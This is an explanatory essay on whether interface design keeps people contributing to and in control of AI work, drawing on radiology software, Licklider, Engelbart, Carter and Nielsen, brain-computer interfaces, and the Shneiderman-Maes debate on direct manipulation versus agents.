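# Interface Design and Human-AI Complementarity: Can Better Interfaces Keep People Contributing and in Control?

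## What interfaces do, and what complementarity and replacement mean

An interface is everything through which a person sees what a machine is doing and tells it what to do, from the layout of a screen to a prompt that asks for approval. Human-computer interaction is the field that studies how the design of interfaces affects what people can do with machines. Artificial intelligence adds the question of whether the person still has a part in a task that the machine can do alone. Human-AI complementarity is the general idea that people and machines add to each other, so there is a reason to keep both.

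Take a radiologist who reads scans for signs of disease. An AI can enter this job in at least three ways.

The AI can make the decision itself. The Berlin company Vara has European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, 2026). Most European screening programmes have each mammogram read twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal (Pixel Magazine, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*, 2026). Any scan the software does not class as clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist. For the scans the software clears, people make all their choices beforehand, chiefly in setting the threshold for "clearly normal".

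The AI can advise the radiologist by marking suspicious areas or giving a confidence score, and the radiologist makes the final determination. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) calls this decision support. One example is DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which detects suspected abnormalities and shows where they are on the image (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

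The AI can also change what the radiologist sees. Imaging Technology News' *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (2026) describes software that builds a three-dimensional view of the bones of the lower spine from a standard MRI scan. The radiologist draws the conclusion from that picture. If the AI renders a bone wrongly, the picture still looks like any other, and there is no marked box for the radiologist to disagree with.

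Clinics can mix these. In one screening workflow that the radiology review describes, the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first human reader. When they disagree, a second person reads the scan. The software therefore replaces a radiologist on only some of the scans.

### The two gulfs

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, treat an interface as two languages. The input language is whatever the user does to specify an action, with or without words, such as turning a steering wheel. The output language is whatever the device shows afterwards. The user has to translate across a gap in each direction.

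The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants and what the machine accepts as a command. Suppose the radiologist wants to know whether a lung nodule has grown since last year, and the viewing software has no command for that. The radiologist must find the old scan, locate the same nodule on it, pick a measuring tool, click on the nodule's edges and then repeat the measurement on the new scan. Hutchins and colleagues use the term "semantic distance" for how much of this procedure the user has to supply. They place a bare machine language at the far extreme, where, in the computer scientist Alan Perlis's words, "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy".

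The gulf of evaluation runs the other way, from the state of the machine back to the user's goal. Their example is an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the display shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it for a while, remember the earlier readings and work out the rate in their head. A display of the rate removes that work by presenting the same information as the quantity the operator wants to know. Similarly, the radiologist sees two nodule diameters on the screen and has to work out the growth.

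Designers can narrow either gulf by bringing the interface closer to how users think about the task. This makes the interface less general, because commands that fit one job closely will fit other jobs badly or not at all. Users can also adapt to the machine, and then a poor interface may come to feel direct. For example, an expert in the text editor vi deletes a word by typing "dw" without conscious thought. Hutchins and colleagues argue that the gulf is still as wide and that practice has only made it easier to cross. Experienced users' comfort with an interface is therefore weak evidence that the interface is good.

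### What a language model changes

A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Breaking an interaction into steps helps show where a language model changes it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) starts from Norman's seven-stage model. The user sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies the actions to carry it out and executes them. The user then perceives the machine's new state, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal.

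With a language model, the user no longer has to specify the actions. The radiologist could simply type "has this nodule grown since last year?" and leave the measuring to the model. This is why Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution. Language models also seem to avoid the old restriction to a narrow set of tasks, since the same text box accepts requests about nodules, tax returns and poetry.

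But part of the difficulty moves to an earlier stage, when the user forms the intention. Unlike a menu, an empty text box doesn't show what the program can do. Subramonyam and colleagues call the new problem the "gulf of envisioning," the distance between a user's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. They divide it into three gaps. The user may not know which tasks the model can accomplish (the capability gap), how to instruct it (the instruction gap), or what the output should look like (the intentionality gap). In their example, a user asks for a toast for Taylor. The model will probably write a bland one, because the user didn't think to mention that Taylor is a best friend who plays golf, that the occasion is a retirement party, or that the toast should last five minutes.

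One way to address this gap is to replace some of the prompt-writing with visible objects that users can manipulate, and another is to try to give models a better picture of the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both. A model can also ask a clarifying question when it needs more information. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well AI assistants support their users' agency, includes a test of whether models do this.

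The gulf of evaluation may well widen. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, but a language model can answer one question in several ways, and Ziems and colleagues point out that a chat window can hide this variation. The model's output is also long and often has no single correct version to compare it with. In radiology, Aidoc's First Read drafts preliminary report text from chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A radiologist can check a marked box by looking at one spot, but checking a drafted report requires testing each sentence against the image and noticing what the draft omits.

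Agents widen the gulf further. An agent is software that carries out a multi-step task for a person and chooses the steps itself. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, consider an agent that fills in a spreadsheet. The cells show values but not the formulas and assumptions behind them. If the agent wrongly filters out some rows early on, the mistake carries into every later total, and the totals may still look plausible. The user has to work out the agent's reasoning from the result.

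### Complementarity in experiments

People use the word "complementarity" for several different things, and some disputes about it are really disputes between definitions.

Experimenters compare scores. Write H for the score of the person alone, A for the score of the AI alone and T for the score of the two together, with higher scores better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two outcomes:

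- Augmentation: T > H. The person does better with the AI than without it.
- Synergy: T > max(H, A). The pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone.

Here are some invented scores, for the number of cancers found in 100 scans that contain one, with false alarms held equal.

| Radiologist alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Together (T) | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 87 | Yes | No |
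| 80 | 90 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 70 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 90 | 78 | No | No |

Synergy always implies augmentation, but augmentation guarantees synergy only when the person alone does at least as well as the AI alone, because max(H, A) is then just H. Once the AI is ahead, improving it raises the score needed for synergy but not the score needed for augmentation. A radiologist and an AI could therefore lose their synergy when a software update makes the AI more accurate, even if the pair's score does not fall.

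The right test depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and the only choice is between a person with the tool and a person without it. Where the AI could work alone, they argue, most people have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would just use the person or the AI, whichever is better. In the table's top row, a hospital that kept the radiologist on every scan would miss three cancers that the AI alone would have found. It might still have good reasons other than accuracy to keep the radiologist.

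Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the same condition in terms of errors and call it "complementarity". A human-AI pair achieves complementarity on a set of cases if its error is smaller than that of either the human or the AI alone. They also list its limitations. The condition is relative, so a poor radiologist and a poor AI can satisfy it by doing slightly better together. It ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it took. A pair can also satisfy it for patients as a whole while doing worse than the AI alone for some group of patients.

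Another limit is that nobody can compute T until the true answers are known, which for a cancer scan may mean waiting for a biopsy or a later examination. A good record over past cases is some reason to trust the pair, but the radiologist cannot tell from it whether to follow the AI on the current scan. The definitions also don't explain what makes synergy likely, although it clearly helps if the person and the AI err on different cases.

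### Complementarity in economics

Economists say a technology complements a kind of work if it makes an extra hour of that work worth more to an employer, and substitutes for it if it makes the extra hour worth less by doing the work instead. This is labour complementarity. Comparing H, A and T can't establish it, because it also depends on wages, prices and how much of the work customers want.

Suppose a clinic has 500 scans to read each day and employs ten radiologists, who read 50 each. It buys an AI tool that lets each of them read 75 a day and miss fewer cancers. Every radiologist does better with the tool than without it, so it augments all ten. But seven radiologists can now read 525 scans a day, and the clinic has only 500, so it can let three people go. If cheaper and faster reading leads doctors to order 750 scans a day instead, the clinic needs all ten again. The tool affects each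 radiologist the same way in both cases, but the number of jobs depends on the demand for scans.

Complementarity also has a looser, popular sense. Legge (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes AI complementarity as the idea that AI tools can and should enhance human capacity. The "should" makes this partly a goal for designers and managers, and an experiment can show that a particular tool falls short of that goal but cannot refute the goal itself. The rest of this discussion uses "synergy" only for the experimental result and "labour complementarity" only for the economic one.

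### Substitution, oversight and control

Substitution, or replacement, means that a machine does a task a person used to do, without that person taking part. It applies to tasks before whole jobs. For example, Vara's software substitutes for radiologists on the mammograms it clears, but radiologists still read the rest. Whether their remaining hours become more or less valuable is again a question about labour complementarity.

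Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, stop or overrule it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces a progression in monitoring, from checking a single prediction or risk score, to judging open-ended text or code, to following an agent whose intermediate steps appear faster than anyone can properly review them.

Meaningful control is oversight in which the person understands enough, has the power and time to act, and does act when it matters. A radiologist with an override button and ten seconds per scan has oversight, but hardly meaningful control. Sabouri and colleagues go further, arguing that meaningful oversight of agents requires the person to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work will not be enough. That would rule out many arrangements in which a person signs off at the end.

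### The positions and what divides them

Some computer scientists, following J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, hold that good interfaces extend human thinking. Some economists want developers to aim for AI that raises the value of human work. The opposing view is that AI should do many tasks alone, or soon will, because the person adds cost, delay or mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether a person with an AI outperforms the AI alone, whether changing the interface changes the result, whether the people operating the AI stay in control, and whether they keep the skills that control requires.

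## The case that interfaces extend human thinking

In 1960, someone who wanted an answer from a computer usually had to work out the whole problem in advance, hand it to a programmer and wait. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published that year, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week, when the battle is already over, the computer calculates for 47 seconds and prints a 20-foot sheet of paper that only suggests a tactic worth simulating.

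Licklider wanted the computer to help while a person was still working out what the problem was. The person would try an idea, the computer would quickly turn up a flaw or an unexpected consequence, and the person would try again. Licklider called this partnership "symbiosis", after species that depend on each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He predicted that it would do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone.

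### One man's working time

His evidence came from his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable. After that he needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also noticed that he had been choosing which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved.

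If the 85 per cent is right and a computer could do all of that work instantly, he could spend the whole day on the remaining 15 per cent and get through nearly seven times as many problems (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). More computer speed would not increase this further, because all of his time would already go to his own thinking.

The figure is shaky, though, because it describes one person, who admitted that the sample was inadequate. He gave up recording in as much detail as he had planned because keeping records had become his main activity. The argument also assumes that preparation can be cleanly separated from thinking, but someone who plots a graph by hand may notice an odd point and start to wonder about it.

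Licklider divided the work between people and computers along the same line. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. People would also handle rare events for which the computer had no routine, because such events can be unlikely individually but too likely to neglect when taken together. He expected computers to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a "clearly secondary" role. That expectation has not held up everywhere, since Vara's mammogram software does the kind of pattern-matching that he gave mainly to people.

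### The obstacles, and a partnership with an end

Several obstacles remained in 1960. A computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. Licklider pictured library-like "thinking centers" connected by wire to each other and to their users. Storing even a good part of the technical literature in computer memory would take billions of bits and perhaps billions of dollars, so he expected books to remain in use. The computer would also need to find a stored item by name or pattern without searching through everything in order.

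He thought that language might be the most serious obstacle. People give each other goals, but programmers had to give computers the exact steps in the exact order. People travelling from Boston to Los Angeles don't write down every turn before they leave. Finally, most computers offered users nothing better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both draw, so that a user could sketch a rough curve or table and have the computer tidy it up. He also wrote that a useful speech recogniser would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, which some organisations thought they could manage in five years.

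Engineers have since removed most of these obstacles, and people can now give language models goals in ordinary words. This makes his prediction much easier to test. It also supports the rival view, because a computer that can work out the steps toward a goal may be able to pursue it without a human partner.

Licklider knew that automation could give people a role without making them partners. In older machinery, the person supplied the initiative and direction, and the machine extended the arm or the eye. In some of the large control systems of the 1950s, operators mainly did the work that designers could not feasibly automate. These systems had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal", and he suggested calling them "humanly extended machines". Their operators were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. By this standard, a radiologist who reads only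 the scans that the software could not clear is extending the machine, so having a person in the process is not enough for symbiosis.

He also expected the partnership to end. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he conceded the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His case for the partnership therefore covers a period of unknown length, and those who would let AI work alone argue that for many tasks this period is ending.

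### The person and the tools as one system

Licklider explained what a computer could take off a person's hands. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to know how tools make people more capable in the first place. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he observed that nobody tackles a complex problem with bare mental abilities. People use four kinds of help:

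- Artifacts: physical objects for handling things or symbols, such as a pencil or a computer.
- Language: the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols for them.
- Methodology: the procedures and strategies with which a person organises the work.
- Training: the practice that makes a person good enough at using the other three.

He treated the person and these four as a single system, and argued that designers should improve it as a whole. He expected a trained person with the tools to show more intelligence than an unaided person could, and he attributed the extra intelligence to the whole system, not to an increase in the person's native intelligence. In the terms of the experiments described earlier, he was claiming augmentation (T > H). Engelbart had little reason to ask about synergy, because in 1962 no machine could do a diplomat's or a scientist's work alone.

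The parts of the system affect each other because large tasks consist of smaller ones. Writing a memo involves planning it, developing the material, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. It also involves deciding what to do and when, which Engelbart called the "executive" capability. A person can plan and compose a short memo in their head but needs pencil and paper for a long one, so a change to the pencil can change how the person plans.

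He illustrated this with an imaginary typewriter that prints each character with a hidden code. The writer can run a pen-like reader over any printed line to make the machine type it again. This is, in effect, an early description of copy and paste. The direct gain is small, just some saved retyping. But a writer who can copy passages easily can put down thoughts in any order and assemble a new draft when the old one becomes tangled. This makes it practical to follow a more complicated line of thought, and worthwhile to keep special files that the writer both adds to and draws on while working.

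Engelbart argued that changes can also travel downwards, when a new high-level method makes a neglected low-level skill useful. For example, labelling every note by subject may be a waste of time for someone who never reuses their notes, but become useful once they start building drafts from them.

This makes the theory hard to test. An experiment that gives people a new tool for an hour leaves their methods, concepts and training unchanged, so it misses most of the effect he predicted. But a defender could explain away almost any failed experiment by saying that the methods had not yet caught up with the tool. The theory is testable only if its defenders say in advance what should improve and how long the methods should take to catch up.

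### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart proposed that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads, such as pencil and paper, affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He tried one experiment to test this. He found it simpler to make an existing tool worse than to build a better one, so he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it.

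| Method | Time to write the same short passage |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Brick and pencil, larger letters | 42 seconds |
| Brick and pencil | 65 seconds |

The brick made the writing less precise as well as slower, and the untrained hand grew tired on a second attempt. Engelbart then asked what civilisation would be like if people had never had a better writing tool. He thought record-keeping, and with it commerce and government, would have developed differently. He also thought the effort of writing down long calculations and arguments would have discouraged people from experimenting with new concepts, and perhaps from trying to extend knowledge at all.

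However, the experiment measured only the writing, and the rest is conjecture. Engelbart described the result as giving his hypothesis "a little intuitive substantiation". Ted Nelson, an admirer, called the brick a beautiful example in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974), but pointed out that Engelbart could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself. The harm done by a worse tool doesn't show that a better one would bring a similar benefit. Once people can write about as fast as they can compose, faster writing may not help much.

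The times in the table strengthen this worry, because the typewriter was almost three times as fast as the pencil, which was about three times as fast as the brick. If losing the pencil would have transformed how people think, one might expect the typewriter to have transformed it too, and it is not obvious that it did. Engelbart could reply that a typewriter helps people put words down but not rearrange them, and that his imaginary machine was meant for rearranging. On this view, changing which operations are easy matters more than raw speed. That seems right, but then the brick experiment is evidence about speed, which is the less important half of his claim.

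Engelbart called the framework "tentative" in a later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), and warned against treating it as a collection of factual statements. He also wrote that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of the whole system, so improving it would require experiments.

### Outsourcing thought or changing it

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, apply the argument to machine learning. They distinguish two uses of a computer. In cognitive outsourcing, a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer, such as the best move in Go. In cognitive transformation, the computer gives the person new objects and operations to think with. They compare these to earlier inventions such as writing, maps and Descartes's method of expressing geometry as algebra. They consider outsourcing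 important but transformation the more profound aim.

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter, 64 pixels by 64, contains 4,096 pixels, and nobody could design a letter by setting 4,096 numbers one at a time. The tool needs only 40. It works like this:

1. A neural network trains on more than 50,000 fonts. It learns to produce a close approximation of each one from a list of 40 numbers, called latent variables. Changing the 40 numbers changes the font.
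2. The user picks some bold fonts and some non-bold fonts as examples. The tool takes the 40 numbers for each font and averages them within each group.
3. The tool subtracts the non-bold average from the bold average. The result is the "bolding vector", a list of 40 numbers that represents the direction from non-bold to bold.
4. To make a new font bolder, the tool adds some of the bolding vector to that font's numbers, and the network turns the total back into 4,096 pixels. Adding more makes the letter bolder, and subtracting makes it lighter.

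Here is an invented example with two latent numbers in place of 40. Suppose the bold fonts average (6, 3) and the non-bold fonts average (3, 2). The bolding vector is (6, 3) − (3, 2) = (3, 1). A new font at (1, 6), moved half a step in that direction, ends up at (2.5, 6.5). (The real tool uses a slightly more complicated kind of addition, to keep the lists of numbers the same length in the geometric sense.)

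The same method works for italics, width, or any other quality that a user can illustrate with examples. Someone who wants to control serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, drags five to ten fonts with serifs into one box and five to ten without into another. The user then adjusts the font and sees the result. This is a form of direct manipulation, an interface style in which people act on visible objects in small, fast, reversible steps.

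When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the bar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This preserves the enclosed space at the top, which professional designers also protect because it keeps the letter legible. Simply adding pixels around the letter's edges would soon fill that space in. The network learned this rule from the examples, without anyone programming it.

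Carter and Nielsen argue that users can internalise a tool's operations as new elements of their thinking. A practised Photoshop user can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", a thought that was impossible before the program existed. They make the same argument about an interface by Zhu and colleagues, which redraws a whole shoe to fit the user's rough sketch. Most people think about shoes in terms of size and colour. With this interface, they could practise thinking in terms of changes, such as a higher top or a sleeker sole, and see each result immediately.

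The font tool is an imperfect example because the most interesting knowledge in it is the rule about enclosed space, and a user can make a hundred fonts bolder without noticing that rule. The user may well internalise "bolder" as a direction any font can move in. But the expertise needed to make a font bolder well stays in the network, which looks a lot like outsourcing. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that such principles are "merely implicit in the model", and say it would be better if the interface made them explicit.

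They admit other flaws. Heavily bolded letters get rough edges and begin to lose their serifs, and many capital Qs have no tail. One bolding vector won't necessarily suit every font, since designers bold serif and sans-serif fonts by different rules. They expected better methods to replace these vectors within a few years. A network can also learn accidental patterns in its examples along with the real one. In some models, adding a "smile" to a face also makes it look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photographs.

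Another worry is that such tools will only produce clichés. A network trained to imitate existing fonts limits the user to similar fonts. Carter and Nielsen think this is acceptable for everyday craft, which mostly recombines good existing practice. They are less sure about work that breaks existing principles, as Picasso's did. For such work, they rely partly on artists who exploit a network's imperfections, and partly on the hope that future models will find principles no person has discovered.

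Their best evidence that representations matter comes from physics. In the 1940s Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman developed different ways to calculate how light and matter interact. Schwinger used conventional algebra, and physicists at a 1948 workshop acclaimed his method immediately. Feynman's new diagrams mystified his audience, but physicists eventually found them more powerful. Since the two methods are mathematically equivalent, this difference is hard to explain except by the representation.

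Carter and Nielsen conclude that an interface beginners find easy may do little to deepen their understanding. If so, a short test on new users could favour the wrong design, and Feynman's diagrams would have failed such a test in 1948. But most strange interfaces are probably bad, so strangeness can't count in a design's favour until people have learned to do something with the design.

### The bandwidth argument

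The proposals so far try to make better use of people's eyes and hands, but others argue that eyes and hands limit bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a person and a machine each second. The idea has roots in the early papers. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", and Engelbart began from the observation that a person acts on the world only through "limited motor channels". The proposed remedy is a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain and turns them into text or commands.

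Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, is the best-known proponent. Fortune (2024) reported his view that people communicate at a few bits per second while AI could communicate at terabits per second, so talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. Musk presents this partly as a safety issue. PC Gamer quotes him saying that people's slow output rate "would diminish the link between humans and computers". In the interview itself, *Transcript for Elon Musk* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years.

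OpenAI makes a more modest version of the argument in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which says technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), Merge Labs raised about $250 million and wants to build a device that is much less invasive than current implants and has more bandwidth. The head of Paradromics, another implant company, described its device in September 2026 as a "conduit between human intention and AI" and expects it to help users query and control AI models. All of these people make implants or invest in them, so they have a commercial reason to see the channel as the bottleneck.

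Existing implants are much slower than those predictions, but they are impressive. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. When he tries to speak, electrodes pick up activity in the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer decodes it into words. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right.

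Everyday use was less accurate. He labelled 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, but this seems to include some he had to fix. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) lists 79% as correct or mostly correct and another 13% as corrected by him.

The table compares this with other rates. The typing implant's rate comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* (2026). The remaining rows come from a 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, which listed 78 words a minute as the record.

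| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 |
| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary (2023) | 62 |
| Speech implant used at home (2026) | 56 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Typing implant (2026) | 22 |

People who cannot speak or type are limited by how fast they can communicate, and these devices let them communicate far faster. People who can speak already communicate twice as fast as the quickest implant in the table allows, without surgery. So far the implants restore an ability that most people have, and the claim that they will extend human thinking is still a forecast.

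The main objection to the forecast is that thought and judgement set the limit. By a rough calculation, choosing one word from a vocabulary of 125,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so 56 words a minute is at most about 16 bits per second. A megabit per second would be nearly 60,000 words every second, which is roughly a short novel and more than anyone has to say.

The home user's record supports the same conclusion. At 56 words a minute, his two million words account for fewer than 600 of his more than 3,800 hours of use. He spent most of the time doing something other than sending words, even though the channel was only a third as fast as conversation. This is only weak evidence, because he spent some of that time listening to people or moving a cursor.

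Licklider's record also fits the objection. He lost hours finding, converting and plotting information, and would have lost most of them even if he could have sent his instructions instantly. Similarly, the user who got a bland retirement toast from a language model hadn't thought of the missing details, so a faster channel would have delivered the same incomplete request a little sooner. A faster output channel also doesn't help people check what comes back.

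Defenders of brain-computer interfaces can reasonably reply that people may leave things out partly because expressing them is tedious, and that words may be a poor way to convey a shape or a movement. A device that picked up what a person meant before they put it into words could supply the missing context. Paradromics reports a small step in this direction, finding that its first participant's brain shows distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech. But imagined speech is still language that the person has already composed. The reply holds only if devices can read intentions that people have not yet put into words, and if those intentions are complete enough to be worth sending.

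For cases where the channel does limit the user, the font tool suggests a simpler remedy, which is to offer operations that let a person specify a great deal with little input. To make a letter bolder, the user sends one number, and the network computes all 4,096 pixels.

### Speed, spreadsheets and thinking

These authors and companies measured almost entirely time or speed, such as the hours in a working day, the seconds to write a passage, and the words per minute through an implant. The larger claim, that a better interface lets people think in ways they otherwise couldn't, rests mostly on examples. Carter and Nielsen judge a tool by whether it helps people think and create in new ways, a standard they describe as subjective and difficult to measure. Their essay reports no experiment on the font tool's users.

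The spreadsheet, which they list alongside Photoshop, illustrates how well such cases support the claim that interfaces extend thinking. A shopkeeper with a paper ledger might work out next year's profit once. With a spreadsheet, they can change the rent in one cell, watch the profit change, and perhaps come to see the shop as a set of quantities that depend on each other. This is plausibly a new way of thinking. But the spreadsheet also does the arithmetic, and that alone could explain why people consider more possibilities. People who already think in terms of linked quantities may also be the most eager to use spreadsheets. And a list of famous successes, from algebra to Feynman's diagrams, leaves out all the notations and programs that people learned without thinking any better.

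A more informative test would give two groups the same computing power through different interfaces, let them practise for months, and then set them new problems, first with the tool and then without it. Engelbart's theory predicts a difference between the groups while they have the tool, but the difference could disappear without it, because he attributes the capability to the whole system, including the tool. Carter and Nielsen make the stronger claim that users internalise the operations. If so, some of the advantage should remain without the tool.

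Licklider's case depends on the person adding something to what a machine could do alone, which none of these comparisons would show. He recommended the partnership because he expected it to produce the main intellectual advances until machines could produce them alone. Carter and Nielsen accept that machines may eventually exceed people on all or most cognitive tasks, but they would still want tools that change how people think. They point out that people enjoy learning chess and Go even though machines play better, and that the benefit of storytelling often comes from making the story. This is a reason to keep building such tools for people who value the activity, but not a reason for a hospital to keep a radiologist on scans that software reads better alone.

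## Direct control by the user or delegation to an agent

Someone using the font tool chooses the examples, makes each adjustment and sees each result. In the 1990s, researchers began to build software that acted on its own initiative, which raised the question of how many steps a person should control. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated this question at two conferences in 1997. A magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

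### Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe a style that some successful programs already used. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, gives three principles:

- The objects and actions of interest stay visible.
- The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
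- Each operation is fast, small and reversible, and its effect appears immediately.

His FilmFinder shows 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. The user drags a slider to set the film length, and the display updates within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear. The user never has to write a query and can undo a step by dragging the slider back.

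A similar display for Maryland's juvenile justice department plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long each had waited for a decision on treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited much longer. The display also showed some odd lines that looked like a bug in the program. Clicking on them revealed young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same drug charge, after police raids. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. The example is good evidence that people notice unexpected things in a well-made display. It is weaker evidence against agents, because a program that searched for unusual clusters might also have found the raids, and Shneiderman reported no comparison.

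Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. People can answer for the result if they can predict what a system will do. When software adapts to them in surprising ways, they have to work out what changed, and they may not know how to change it back. His own camera provided an example. Maes had suggested that its autofocus was a kind of agent, and during the Atlanta debate a colleague used it to photograph the speakers. Almost all the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on the centre of the frame, where there was a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman put some of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, some on the colleague, and perhaps some on the manufacturer for giving the user too little feedback.

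He did not oppose automation. For repetitive work he recommended macros (recorded sequences of steps) and control panels, where users set what they want in advance. A car radio's preset buttons work this way. The driver finds a station, holds a button down to store it, and knows what the button will do next time.

### Maes's case for delegation

Maes used "agent" for software that learns a user's interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as those interests change. She argued that computing had outgrown the style Shneiderman defended. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its owner had put there, but by 1997 it gave access to the web, which changed constantly and which nobody had organised. The typical user was no longer a professional but a consumer who could not program a video recorder. People also had more and more to keep track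 of, and Maes argued that past some point they have to delegate.

Better displays would not remove the need to delegate. Maes said that even if her car came with a flawless interface for engine repairs, she would leave the job to someone else. This seems right, since a good interface makes a job easier but does not give people the time or desire to do it.

Her group's agents differed in how much they had to guess about what users wanted. Letizia inferred a user's interests from the web pages they visited and looked ahead for links they might like. Kasbah sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before lowering the price. Shneiderman doubted that software could reliably work out what users intended. His doubt applies to Letizia but hardly to Kasbah, whose user sets the goal and the limits and delegates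 only the haggling.

### What each conceded

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts. He accepted adaptive algorithms if they worked out of sight and left the controls predictable, as when a car engine adjusts to the temperature but the driver still just turns the key. He praised Firefly, Maes's entertainment recommender, but said he could find no agents on its website, only things to click on.

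Maes conceded more. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she wrote that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage, she called the two complementary and said users still needed a good interface so that they could bypass the agent. She accepted that people who delegate lose some control and don't learn the skill they hand over, and agreed that they should take responsibility for what their agents do.

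She made her most important concession when someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. She said she had been working on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

Maes thought much of the dispute arose because she and Shneiderman were looking at different problems. His examples involved trained users and orderly databases, while hers involved casual users and the web. That explains a lot of the dispute, but they still disagreed about whether software can infer what people want. Shneiderman also said natural-language interfaces had not been a success, a judgement that language models have since made out of date. His related point, that vague statements of a goal are rarely effective, has held up better, as the bland retirement toast shows.

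### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes interfaces that combine the two approaches by letting either the person or the software take the next step. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked with the email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

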